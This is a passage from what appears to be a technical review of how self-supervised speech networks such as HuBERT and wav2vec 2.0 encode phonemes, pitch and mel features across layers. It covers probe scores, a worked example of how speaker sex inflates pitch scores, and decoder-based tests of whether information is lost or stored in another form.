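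The exact layer numbers are uncertain, because each network was trained only once and layer 5 led by less than 0.002. Averages over several layers are more reliable. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. A linear probe showed an even larger rise in the upper layers, so the shift toward those layers doesn't depend on the other probe's extra capacity.

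A plausible explanation is that the upper layers have to prepare the network's predictions. To predict clusters of MFCCs, they have to return to describing the sound. They can keep phoneme information when predicting the second-stage clusters, because those clusters come from activations that already separate phonemes fairly well. If so, using an old feature as a training target affects both how closely the network agrees with that feature and in which layers researchers find concepts the network was never given, such as phonemes.

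### Missing, or stored in another form

In HuBERT's second stage, F0 was harder to read from the middle layers than from the bottom ones. The score in layers 5 to 8 averaged 0.78, compared with 0.85 at the end of the first stage, and the lowest was about 0.69. In wav2vec 2.0's middle layers, the score was between 0.68 and 0.77. Yet pitch relative to the speaker's range was easiest to read from those middle layers. Tanibata and colleagues think the network converts pitch into a more abstract form there.

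A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reference matters. Suppose a test has equal numbers of men and women, with the average pitches of 133 and 234 Hz that Ravanelli and Bengio give, and each person's pitch varies around their group's average with a standard deviation of 25 Hz. The variance is 50.5², or 2,550, between the groups and 625 within each speaker. A layer that encodes only whether the speaker is a man or a woman scores r² = 2,550/3,175 = 0.80 for F0. A layer that perfectly encodes the changes in each speaker's pitch, but not whether the speaker is a man or a woman, scores 0.20.

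A layer can therefore score low for F0 while representing intonation very well, or score high without representing it at all. Real speakers vary more than this example allows, but a score for F0 should always come with the score for predicting each speaker's average. Predicting how far each moment is from the speaker's average, in semitones, would be a finer test than the high-or-low label.

Low scores for mel features in upper layers are just as ambiguous. Vaidya and colleagues tried to rule out the limits of linear probes as the cause by repeating some analyses on HuBERT with what they call "linear MLPs", networks that compress the activations to 50 numbers. They found no difference. But if these networks have no activation function, as the name suggests, they are still linear and can't detect mel information stored in a nonlinear form.

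Their brain recordings are more informative. They used each layer, and several sets of hand-engineered features, to predict the brain activity of people listening to the stories. HuBERT's layer 9 predicted it best and mel features predicted it worst. Layer 9's predictions didn't improve when they added two other hand-engineered descriptions, one of changes in the spectrum and one of how the mouth produces each phoneme. Layer 9 may have lost parts of these descriptions, but not parts that helped to predict the listeners' responses.

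A network whose only input is mel features can also represent them in a very different form. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) compared nine networks that all receive log-mel features. By two measures of similarity, all nine produced representations very different from that input. Some had learned to predict the next mel features, so they must have kept a good deal of information about them. In one of these, phoneme errors and prediction errors fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.99.

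Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, offer a way to tell whether a layer has lost information or encodes it in a different form. For each layer, they train a decoder to rebuild the sound or its mel features from the activations, then apply that decoder to other layers. If the decoder for layer 3 fails on layer 9 but layer 9's own decoder succeeds, the information is still there in another form. If both fail, the information may be gone, or layer 9's decoder may be too weak to recover it.

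They also measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over different directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the score is 1, and if one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.12. In most networks this spread score falls only from about 0.82 in the first layer to 0.75 in the last, but in wav2vec 2.0 it drops almost to the level of mel features near the last layer. Tanibata and colleagues' phoneme and stress scores for wav2vec 2.0 also fall in its last two layers. A low spread score alone doesn't show that information is missing, since mel features have a low score too and speech recognisers worked with them for decades.

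Researchers could check pitch by decoding a middle layer back into speech and running an ordinary pitch tracker on the result. If the rebuilt voice rises and falls at the right moments but is too high or too low overall, the layer has probably kept the intonation but lost the speaker's average pitch. If the pitch is right throughout, the layer has kept F0 in a form that the probe could not fully recover.
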